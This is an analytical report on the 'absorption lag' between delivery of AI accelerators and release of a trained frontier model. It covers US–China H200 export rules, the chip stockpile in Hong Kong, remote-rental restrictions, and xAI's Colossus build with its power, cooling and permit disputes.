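# How quickly a sudden inflow of AI chips can become frontier training runs

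## From delivered chips to a trained model

AI models such as GPT, Claude and Grok are produced by training runs, in which many specialised chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine what the model produces. These chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. The largest runs use a hundred thousand chips or more, and a developer with only a few thousand could not complete one in a reasonable time.

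A developer that is short of AI chips can quickly get many more when a government lifts a restriction or a company closes a large purchase. A new model comes later, because the chips first need a building, electricity, a network and working software, and the training run then takes months. The absorption lag is the time from the delivery of chips to the release of a model trained on them. The name echoes "absorptive capacity", the economists' term for how well a firm or country can use outside knowledge or money.

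The lag matters because the largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If that pace holds, needing an extra year to absorb its chips sets a developer back, relative to the largest runs, as much as having only a fifth as many chips would.

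### Why access can return suddenly

The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require licenses for the most powerful ones. Nvidia designed slower versions that fell below the limits, the department redrew the limits in October 2023 to cover those too, and Nvidia responded with another slower chip, the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the H20 as the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally buy until January 2026. On 13 January, the department stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of the H200, which is about six times as powerful, and began reviewing them case by case. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to American users, and each chip must pass through a US testing laboratory on its way from Taiwan, which lets Washington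 collect a 25% tariff. Even so, the paper cites an estimate that the rule would let Chinese buyers import just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. A change like this takes one decision in Washington, and the chips may already exist, as with the roughly 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong.

Some analysts expect such chips to produce trained models soon. Khan, Burga and colleagues argue in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that H200s would let Chinese labs build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. Others expect the process to be slow, both because of the work needed between delivery and training and because Tang and Tran think Beijing is unlikely to let its companies absorb foreign chips without restriction.

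### The chain of steps

Turning a supply of chips into a released model requires permission to import them, a building, power and cooling, a network, software and trial runs, followed by pre-training, post-training and release.

Both governments have to give permission. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves imports selectively and sometimes ties approval to purchases of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. A developer can avoid this step and several later ones by renting chips in a data center abroad. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to this kind of remote access.

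The chips then need a data center with enough power to run them. An H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, draws up to 700 watts, as does the H200, which has the same processor but more and faster memory. When Epoch AI estimated the electricity that went into xAI's Grok 4 model, it multiplied the chips' draw by 2.03 to account for switches and other hardware, and by a further 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. On those assumptions, 100,000 H200s need about 142 megawatts for the computing equipment and about 170 megawatts in total. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data center, roughly six times as large, takes about two years to build.

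A data center's GPUs become operational some time after the building does, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Technicians first have to install the servers, connect the cooling and test everything. For its counts in *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI assumes that chips are deployed three months after they are sold.

The network, or interconnect, links the chips inside each server or rack and across the cluster. No single chip can hold a frontier model or process all its training text, so each chip takes a share of the work and exchanges results with the others at every step of the run. A slow or broken link can therefore leave thousands of chips idle.

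Software can be an underrated source of delay. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, supplies the lower layers, but a frontier developer writes much of the rest itself, including the code that divides the model among the chips, feeds in data, and saves checkpoints (copies of the run's state from which training restarts after a failure). *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports Musk as saying that his engineers spent about six to eight months rewriting the company's training, reinforcement learning and inference software from scratch in C and C++. The company chose this delay, since it already had working software, but a developer that moves to an unfamiliar kind of chip may be unable to avoid one.

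Before the main run, researchers train smaller models to find the best design and data mix. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run. A mistake in the training recipe that is discovered two months into the run wastes two months of computing on the whole cluster.

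Pre-training comes next and is usually the longest stage. The model predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text, and after every batch the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable product. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the software rewards the good ones. Developers choose how much compute to spend on each stage. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI made GPT-5 in 2025 by doing as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, because a larger pre-training run lasting several months, followed by post-training, would have taken too long.

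The period between initial training and release can be short. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), Musk said on 18 July 2026 that initial training of Grok 4.6, a model with 2 trillion parameters, would finish the following week. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released the model on 12 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). If initial training ended on schedule, the release came about three weeks later.

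### Which steps overlap

Much of the preparation can happen before any chips arrive. A developer can construct the building while it waits for a license, and its engineers can write software and do trial runs on chips the company already owns. A site can also open one hall at a time. Epoch AI thinks that, with engineering effort, a developer can add newly acquired chips to a run already under way, so pre-training doesn't have to wait for the last delivery.

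Other steps have a fixed order. Nothing runs without power and cooling. A large synchronized run needs a working network, post-training needs a pre-trained model to start from, and release waits for post-training. The absorption lag is therefore shorter than the sum of all the steps. To a first approximation it is

absorption lag ≈ longest preparation still unfinished at delivery + installation + pre-training + post-training and release

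If the building, power and software are ready when the chips arrive, the process takes a little under seven months: three months for installation, 90 days for pre-training and three weeks for the rest. Epoch AI's three months start at the sale, so installation alone may be quicker. If construction starts only when the chips arrive, preparing the site could add up to two years, depending on its size and how soon a power supply is available.

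OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after pre-training it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate campus in Texas, according to 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to Epoch AI, that campus, in Abilene, had the computing capacity of about 130,000 H100s in late September 2025 and 250,000 in late December. This suggests that it took about eight to eleven months to get from working chips to a released model, depending on which batch of chips one counts from.

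Grok 5 has taken longer. It was intended for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis, which had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company planned to release the model in the first quarter of 2026, and in early December 新智元 reported that it was still not out. The company released smaller Grok models in the meantime. The length of the lag therefore depends on which model one counts, and a developer may well have a new model ready long before it completes a frontier-scale run, meaning one about as large as the largest known at the time.

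### How much training a stock of chips can do

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. Four quantities determine that total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. It is higher when the chip uses fewer bits to store each number, because shorter numbers are quicker to process. Khan and colleagues give 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 with 8-bit numbers, and the H200 has the same speed. With 16-bit numbers the rate is half that, about 989 trillion. This is the "dense" figure, which excludes the speedup from skipping zeros. Utilization is the share of peak speed that does useful training work. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and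 for repairs.

Take 100,000 H200s at 35% utilization for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example reaches a little over half of that. At the same speed and utilization, the time needed to match Grok 4 depends only on the number of chips:

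| H200s in the run | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 years |
| 50,000 | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 5.5 months |
| 200,000 | 2.7 months |

The plan in the top row is unrealistic. Khan and colleagues note that recent generations of chips have stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, so the hardware would be obsolete before the run ended. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would be more than a thousand times the size of Grok 4 by the end of the run. The plan in the second row is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months.

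Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fiftieth of the Grok 4 figure. Ten thousand H200s could supply that much compute in roughly a month.

The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which 100,000 chips would complete in 102 days rather than the 5.5 months (167 days) given in the table. Its estimates of chip-hours and total compute are consistent only if each chip delivered about 57% of its 16-bit peak or part of the work used 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, and its table of models labels the compute figure "Speculative".

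Somebody has probably done a larger run since. 财经网 describes GPT-6 Astra as the largest training run in OpenAI's history but gives no FLOP figure. The campus's 250,000 H100-equivalents equal about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each some 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If OpenAI used those chips for 90 days at 35% utilization, a rough estimate for the run is 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than Grok 4. The type of chip, the utilization and the duration are all guesses. Two models in training at Colossus 2, with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, may use even more compute. It is therefore best to treat 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the minimum for a frontier run at the end of 2026.

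### Why a country's total is not one cluster

The formula applies to chips that work together on one run, but export debates usually concern national totals. No country can use all its chips on a single run, so putting a national total into the formula underestimates the training time. For example, the formula gives 17 days for a million H200s at 35% utilization to match Grok 4's training compute.

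Different companies own the chips, and most of those companies are not training frontier models. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute worldwide probably does not go to frontier AI. The leading developers also divide their chips between research, training and inference (running finished models for users), the three uses that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers. Even a single site may serve several customers. Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rented capacity there and at the older Colossus site for $1.25 billion a month, according to a May 2026 SpaceX securities filing quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). The rental covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 新智元.

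Chips in different cities can share a training run only over long-distance links, which are far slower than those inside a building. Developers can split training across sites, but this takes extra engineering, so a country's largest single site is a better guide than its total chip count to the largest run it can easily do. By that measure, China is well behind. In January 2026, Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, while the largest American site had 470,000. Colossus 2 has since reached 1.5 million. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 105,000.

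A million H200s would fill nearly eight sites the size of Zhangbei. If ten Chinese companies split them equally and each kept half of its share for research and serving users, each would have 50,000 chips for its main run. It would then need 11 months of uninterrupted training to match Grok 4.

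## Nvidia's H200 chips held in Hong Kong

The scenario of a million H200s in Chinese data centers remains hypothetical. President Trump approved sales of the chip to China in December 2025. Eleven months later, about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, and known deliveries to the mainland totaled tens of thousands. Most of the chips still lack permission, which is the first step, and that delay has already lasted longer than the roughly seven months the other steps would take at a prepared site.

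### From approval to the first deliveries

In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the detailed terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 January and covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200's total is about 15,800.

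The cap on shipments to China uses the same measure and is set at half of all sales of the product to American users up to the date of the application, so a chip that has sold in America for years starts with a large allowance. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. The required laboratory test may cover a sample of each shipment rather than every chip.

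China initially blocked H200s at customs in January. About two weeks later, it conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million.

By May the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including those three and the retailer JD.com, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) gives the limit as 75,000 chips per customer, or about 750,000 for ten. The *Financial Times* later put it at 100,000 each, but The Next Web found no record of a change. None of these chips had shipped when the May approvals came out. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a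 "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

The first substantial deliveries came in the weeks before 18 August, when the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had begun telling Chinese customers they could order again. Each purchase still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

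*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November carried by AsiaOne, cites two people who put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered mainland China through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large-volume imports.

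| Point in the process | H200s |
|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies, January 2026 | about 2 million |
| Conditional Chinese clearance for three companies, early 2026 | over 400,000 |
| US licenses for about ten companies, May | about 750,000 |
| Ceiling on Chinese approvals, reported in July | under 200,000 |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, reported in August | about 20,000 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 |

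If Kessler's July count was complete, nearly the whole stockpile reached Hong Kong in under four months. Many of the chips already existed. The *Financial Times* reported in August that Nvidia had about 500,000 in stock, mainly for Chinese customers.

Hong Kong is a natural place for H200 shipments to stop because US export law treats the city as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. A licensed shipment that reaches Hong Kong has therefore already cleared US export controls, but China can still keep the chips out of the mainland. More than half of China's chip imports pass through the city, about $124 billion worth between January and May 2026.

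The Next Web attributes the delay to Beijing rather than Washington. That explanation fits the period since May better than the months before, when American licensing was also incomplete. Kessler has since pressed his staff at the Commerce Department to speed up approvals and in some cases intervened himself, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

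### Why Beijing rations the chips

China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, which the US has cut off before and could cut off again. It also wants them to buy Chinese chips, because domestic chipmakers need the revenue to improve their products and build more factories. In late 2025 the government banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, and in June 2026 it drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centers. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this motive in May to explain Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the H200.

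The companies still have a strong reason to want the H200. Huawei and other Chinese firms have chips that rival the H20 but remain far behind the H200, according to TRT World. Unofficial market prices also show that the H200 is scarce on the mainland, although 600,000 more are in Hong Kong. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, or at least 750,000 yuan per chip, about three times the price a year earlier.

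Beijing's compromise is to treat training and inference differently. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. Total H200 approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, half the number Beijing had conditionally cleared for just three companies earlier in the year.

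This division uses domestic chips for inference, which they do best. A company can serve users from many small groups of chips, each running its own copy of a finished model, and if one group fails, the others keep working. A large training run needs thousands of chips working in sync for months, and software tested at that scale. Goel reports that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, but most still train on Nvidia's. Demand for inference also grows with the number of users, so reserving it for Chinese chips gives their makers a large and expanding market.

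If companies follow the guidance, a larger share of the H200s that enter China will go to training than is typical for a company's chips. A small quota would therefore be more useful for training than its size suggests. A company could get some of the same benefit without the guidance by moving its older Nvidia chips to inference when the new ones arrive.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. Cards in the RTX Pro line generally lack the fast direct links that connect H200s inside a server, so they suit inference and smaller training jobs better than a frontier-scale run. The size of the order suggests that the three companies do not expect Chinese chips to meet all their inference needs, even if Beijing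 would prefer that they use domestic chips. With so many of these cards in the total, the number of Nvidia chips China buys is a poor guide to how much frontier training it can do.

### Whether Hong Kong could power them

Beijing has told companies that they may use H200s in Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland can access the chips over network links, so a company could in principle train models in Hong Kong without importing the chips into the mainland. Limited electricity and space in Hong Kong make this difficult.

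An H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and network equipment is included, on the assumptions Epoch AI used for Grok 4. The stockpile would therefore need

600,000 × 1.4 kW = 840,000 kW, or 0.84 GW

of IT power. Cooling and power conversion would bring the total to about 1 GW.

Hong Kong's data centers had 581 megawatts of IT capacity at the end of 2025, excluding cooling, according to the *Hong Kong Data Center Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Study* (2026) by The Green Earth, a local environmental group. The 600,000 chips would need 840 megawatts, also excluding cooling. If all existing users moved out, the city could run about 415,000 of the chips. The capacity is divided among 47 operators, which average about 12 megawatts each. That is enough for some 8,800 H200s, fewer than one of the 10,000-chip batches that Beijing has been admitting.

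Little of this space is likely to be free. The property firm CBRE expects vacancy in Hong Kong's data centers to fall over 12 to 18 months because demand is steady and little new supply is coming soon. For illustration, if a fifth of the capacity were vacant, it could power about 83,000 H200s spread over many buildings. ByteDance and Tencent have no data centers of their own in the city, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. "Everyone needs the chips but struggles to find a way to use them," a person familiar with the situation told the *Financial Times*, quoted in TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026).

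Developers are planning or building another 671 megawatts of capacity, including the 220-megawatt Sandy Ridge Data Park, which could hold about 157,000 H200s if it took no other customers. The Green Earth estimates that Sandy Ridge alone would use 1.754 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 3.8% of Hong Kong's electricity consumption in 2024. On the same assumptions, the full stockpile would use about 6.7 billion kilowatt-hours, or 14.5%. That is four times as much as the railway operator uses, which is currently the city's largest electricity customer.

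So Hong Kong could house tens of thousands of H200s fairly soon, probably in several separate clusters. The rest would have to go to the mainland, where they would fill four to five sites the size of Alibaba's at Zhangbei. If Beijing gave its approval, only companies that already have powered buildings ready could start training quickly, since a new site of that size can take two years to build.

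Storing the chips also shortens the time they can be used for frontier training. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024. If it stays useful for frontier training for about four years, as Khan and colleagues found for recent generations, another year in a warehouse would use up much of the time it has left.

### Why small batches hold back the largest run

Beijing has been releasing the chips in lots of about 10,000 per company. This does more to limit the biggest model that China can train than to limit how much training it does overall. Suppose that it admits 200,000 H200s, the top of the reported range, and that companies train on all of them for 90 days at 35% utilization:

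| Who holds the 200,000 chips | Compute of all runs together | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Ten companies with 20,000 each | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Twenty companies with 10,000 each | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A single owner of all the chips could slightly exceed the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If the chips were split evenly among twenty owners, each would be limited to about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute, which is still enough to train a strong model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

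Spreading deliveries over time delays large training runs. A company that receives 10,000 chips every three months, starting on the first day, and wants to use 40,000 in one 90-day run would have enough chips at the start of the tenth month and finish at the end of the twelfth. A company that received all 40,000 on the first day could finish the same run nine months earlier. While waiting, the first company could use its early batches for experiments and smaller models. Over the full year, it would get 62.5% as much chip time as the company that received everything at once.

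Companies can reduce both effects. They can add H200s to Nvidia chips they already own, or begin a run on the first batch and expand it as more arrive. They could also pool their chips, but competitors would have to agree on whose model to train. A company planning a large run also needs to know when the next batch will come, which is hard to predict when each purchase needs its own approval.

### Renting chips that are already running

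A Chinese developer can avoid most of these obstacles by renting chips in another country, where the data center's owner has already imported them, found the power and connected the network. The developer can start training once it has copied over its software and data. If its code is ready, the absorption lag shrinks to the time needed for pre-training and the work that follows, or a little under four months on the earlier figures. The developer can also rent newer chips than it is allowed to buy, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, is still barred from export to China.

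The route existed because American controls covered shipments of chips but not remote use of them. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department made clear that Chinese-headquartered companies need licenses for advanced chips wherever they operate. This made it harder for them to own clusters abroad, but they could still rent from foreign owners. Many Chinese developers train their models this way, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

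Three restrictions followed in November. The first came from Nvidia, which told cloud providers to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business, according to a *Financial Times* report of 3 November. Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts.

A US rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centers using advanced chips now need a license if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. The rule does much of what the House of Representatives had sought to do with its remote-access bill.

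A week later, some chip sellers went further than either, telling neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) that they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese customers. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter.

Within days, owners responded by putting thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Asian operators began to look for American tenants. Rental prices for the B300 fell by about 7% in a month. New users can take over these chips quickly because the chips don't have to move, which also made them attractive to Chinese developers.

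The effect on Chinese training will probably be slower. Nvidia's 49% limit did not affect existing contracts, and the sellers' condition restricts new supply. How much capacity Chinese companies lose from data centers already in operation will depend on which of them need licenses and whether the Commerce Department grants them. The loss would strengthen companies' case for asking Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong. But a company that replaced a rented B300 cluster with those chips would get slower hardware, and it would have to get import approval, find a site with power and install everything before it could resume training at scale.

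## Building the site, power and cooling for xAI's Colossus

In 2024 xAI could buy Nvidia chips freely, but it had no data center big enough to train its next model, Grok 3. It first tried to arrange the training on Oracle's cloud, according to Epoch AI, then decided that buying chips and running its own site would be faster. It built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, and had it online 122 days after starting work. This is the fastest well-documented build of a frontier-scale cluster, so 122 days is a rough lower limit for how long the physical steps take.

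### From an empty factory to Grok 3

xAI leased a former appliance factory instead of putting up a building. Musk announced that the cluster was online on 2 September 2024, as Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet bolsters Colossus prowess* reports, which puts the start of work at about 3 May. People had told the company to expect 24 months, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, indicated that such projects can take up to four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk is doubling the world's largest AI GPU cluster*.

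Training began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor, according to Nvidia (2024). It probably began in only one of the site's four halls, which hold 25,000 chips each and did not all open at once. Epoch AI counts 25,000 chips at the site on 11 August, three weeks before Musk's announcement. Tom's Hardware was therefore probably wrong to treat the 19 days as the time needed to set up the whole cluster.

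xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and said it had used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Pre-training had ended in early January, according to *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the launch.

| Milestone | Date | Time to Grok 3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts on the site | about 3 May 2024 | 290 days |
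| First rack arrives | by 23 July 2024 | at least 209 days |
| 25,000 chips in place | 11 August 2024 | 190 days |
| 100,000 chips online | 2 September 2024 | 168 days |
| Pre-training ends | early January 2025 | about 6 weeks |
| 200,000 chips online | about 3 February 2025 | 14 days |

The date for the first rack assumes that training had begun by the time the first 25,000 chips were in place. The absorption lag was about seven months from that rack, or five and a half from the day all 100,000 chips were online. Seven months is also the rough estimate for a site whose building, power and software are ready, but xAI divided the time differently: it installed the chips in well under three months and may have spent nearly five on pre-training.

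xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs, in 92 days by its own count. The two building periods add up to 214 days, yet the company's timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the larger cluster. The 92 days probably leave out some preparation, since Nvidia reported in late October 2024 that the expansion was already under way.

The second 100,000 chips can't have contributed much to Grok 3, because xAI finished installing them about a month after pre-training ended. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI's announcement of the model, described Grok 3 as still in training and said the company was preparing larger models for the full cluster. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, about five months after xAI completed the expansion.

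### How xAI found the power

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 170 megawatts, including cooling, under the assumptions Epoch AI used for Grok 4. In July 2024 the Memphis site had 8 megawatts of grid power, enough for about 4,700 chips. Its substation could handle up to 50 megawatts, enough for about 29,000 chips. xAI asked for 150 megawatts, still slightly less than the 170 needed.

A 1.1-gigawatt gas-fired power plant stood across the street, but electricity reaches a customer only through lines and transformers big enough to carry it. Utilities need time to install those.

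xAI filled the gap with mobile gas turbines. A turbine on a trailer arrives already assembled, so a site with a large enough gas main can have it generating long before a utility could finish an upgrade. The company also installed Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers, to steady the supply.

xAI did the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2, a few miles away, again starting with an existing building. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. The company put turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and by July 2026 that plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Epoch AI's record for Colossus 2 starts on 28 February 2025 with no working chips. The site had 280,000 H100-equivalents less than eight months later, and 560,000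 after 13 months.

### Why training makes power demand swing

The chips in a large training run repeat a short cycle of computing and exchanging results. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that computing takes much more power than exchanging results. Because the chips go through the cycle in step, the whole cluster's power demand falls when they exchange results and rises again when they resume computing.

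*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop in an H100's power draw at 80%, within milliseconds, when it switches from computing to communicating. A run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. The cycle repeats every few seconds, with further interruptions when the run saves a checkpoint or restarts after a fault. In an ordinary cloud data center, millions of small, unrelated jobs run at once, and their swings in power draw largely cancel out. Inference doesn't cause similar swings either, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), so a site that serves users without trouble may still need new equipment before it can host a large training run.

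Turbines cannot follow changes this fast. According to Jensen and colleagues, a quick turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, so it would need about one and a half to three minutes to follow a 28-megawatt drop, but the chips return to full power within seconds. While supply and demand do not match, the voltage and frequency drift, which can damage generators and other equipment on the same line. Swings that repeat at a regular rhythm can also set off vibrations in heavy machinery. In 2019 a load that oscillated once every four seconds damaged generators hundreds of miles away. A cluster that runs on its own turbines is probably more exposed than one on a large grid, where the swings are small compared with the demand from thousands of other customers.

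A battery between the power supply and the chips solves much of the problem. It charges with the unused power when the chips pause, and when they resume, it discharges until the generators catch up. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), an account of a site tour sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, reports that xAI's team added the Megapacks after finding that millisecond spikes and drops in power put too much stress on the system.

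The amount of energy involved is small. Suppose the 50,000-GPU run stops and the battery lets the supply fall evenly over 30 seconds. It then has to absorb

½ × 28,000 kW × 30 s = 420,000 kJ ≈ 117 kWh

which is roughly what the battery of a large electric car holds. The difficulty is that the battery must react almost instantly and do so over and over. In one power trace that Jensen and colleagues used for testing, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, or some 3,900 times a day. Most data centers already have batteries for power failures, but these store only a few minutes' worth of energy and cannot provide sustained, repeated smoothing, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

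Large site batteries leave the wiring inside the building exposed to power swings, and the owner has to buy enough of them in advance for the site's expected peak. Jensen and colleagues propose smoothing the power at each rack instead, with capacitors and inductors for the fastest changes and a small battery for the slower ones. Their 10-kilowatt prototype turned an 80% drop in power into a gradual decline over tens of seconds.

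A developer in a hurry can use software that makes the chips do extra work whenever their power draw would otherwise fall. This wastes electricity but works on machines the developer already has, which is partly why Oracle chose a version of it, according to its *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. A developer with no solution to these power swings may not get a grid connection. Jensen and colleagues cite recent cases in which new data centers failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

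### Why the racks need liquid cooling

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At Colossus, Kennedy saw racks of eight servers, with eight H100s in each server. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 64 chips in a rack produce about 90 kilowatts of heat. A traditional data center rack drew up to about 30 kilowatts, according to Jensen and colleagues.

Air carries little heat for its volume. Fans would have to push about five cubic meters of air through the rack every second to remove 90 kilowatts, assuming the air warmed by 15°C. With the same warming, about 1.4 liters of water per second could remove that heat. Operators could keep using air by spreading the chips over more racks, but that would lengthen the connections between chips, which need to be close together because they exchange results every few seconds.

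Colossus therefore brings liquid directly to the chips. The coolant flows through metal blocks mounted on them, picks up heat, and returns to a pumping unit at the bottom of the rack. There it passes the heat to a separate loop of water that runs through the building. Pipes carry the warm water to chillers outside, which cool it and send it back.

Fans still cool the memory, power supplies and some other parts. They blow the warm air through a radiator in the rack's rear door, which transfers that heat to the building's water too. Each rack therefore adds almost no heat to the room, so xAI did not need massive air-handling machines.

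The plumbing has to be in place before the racks can run. A company with an older, air-cooled hall may have enough electricity for a delivery of H100s or H200s but still have to install pipes, pumps and chillers or leave much of the floor empty. Water supply can also be a constraint. xAI's plans for Memphis called for a million gallons a day. Newer systems can use much less. *Microsoft CEO says its AI data centers consume less water* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares the water needs of the company's latest sites to those of a single restaurant.

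### Pollution and lawsuits

xAI ran its turbines before it had air permits, and people living near both sites got the noise and exhaust. In Memphis it operated as many as 35 turbines for months without pollution controls before the county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, as Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, reports. The temporary machines ran under a 364-day exemption, according to Tri-State Defender. Lawyers for environmental groups argued that the exemption did not make them legal, but a local board upheld the permit by 6 votes to 1 that December.

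The dispute over Southaven is larger. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The fleet then turned out to be much bigger. Regulators' emails put it at 59 turbines (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*), and Gaffney gives the state's count in July as 69.

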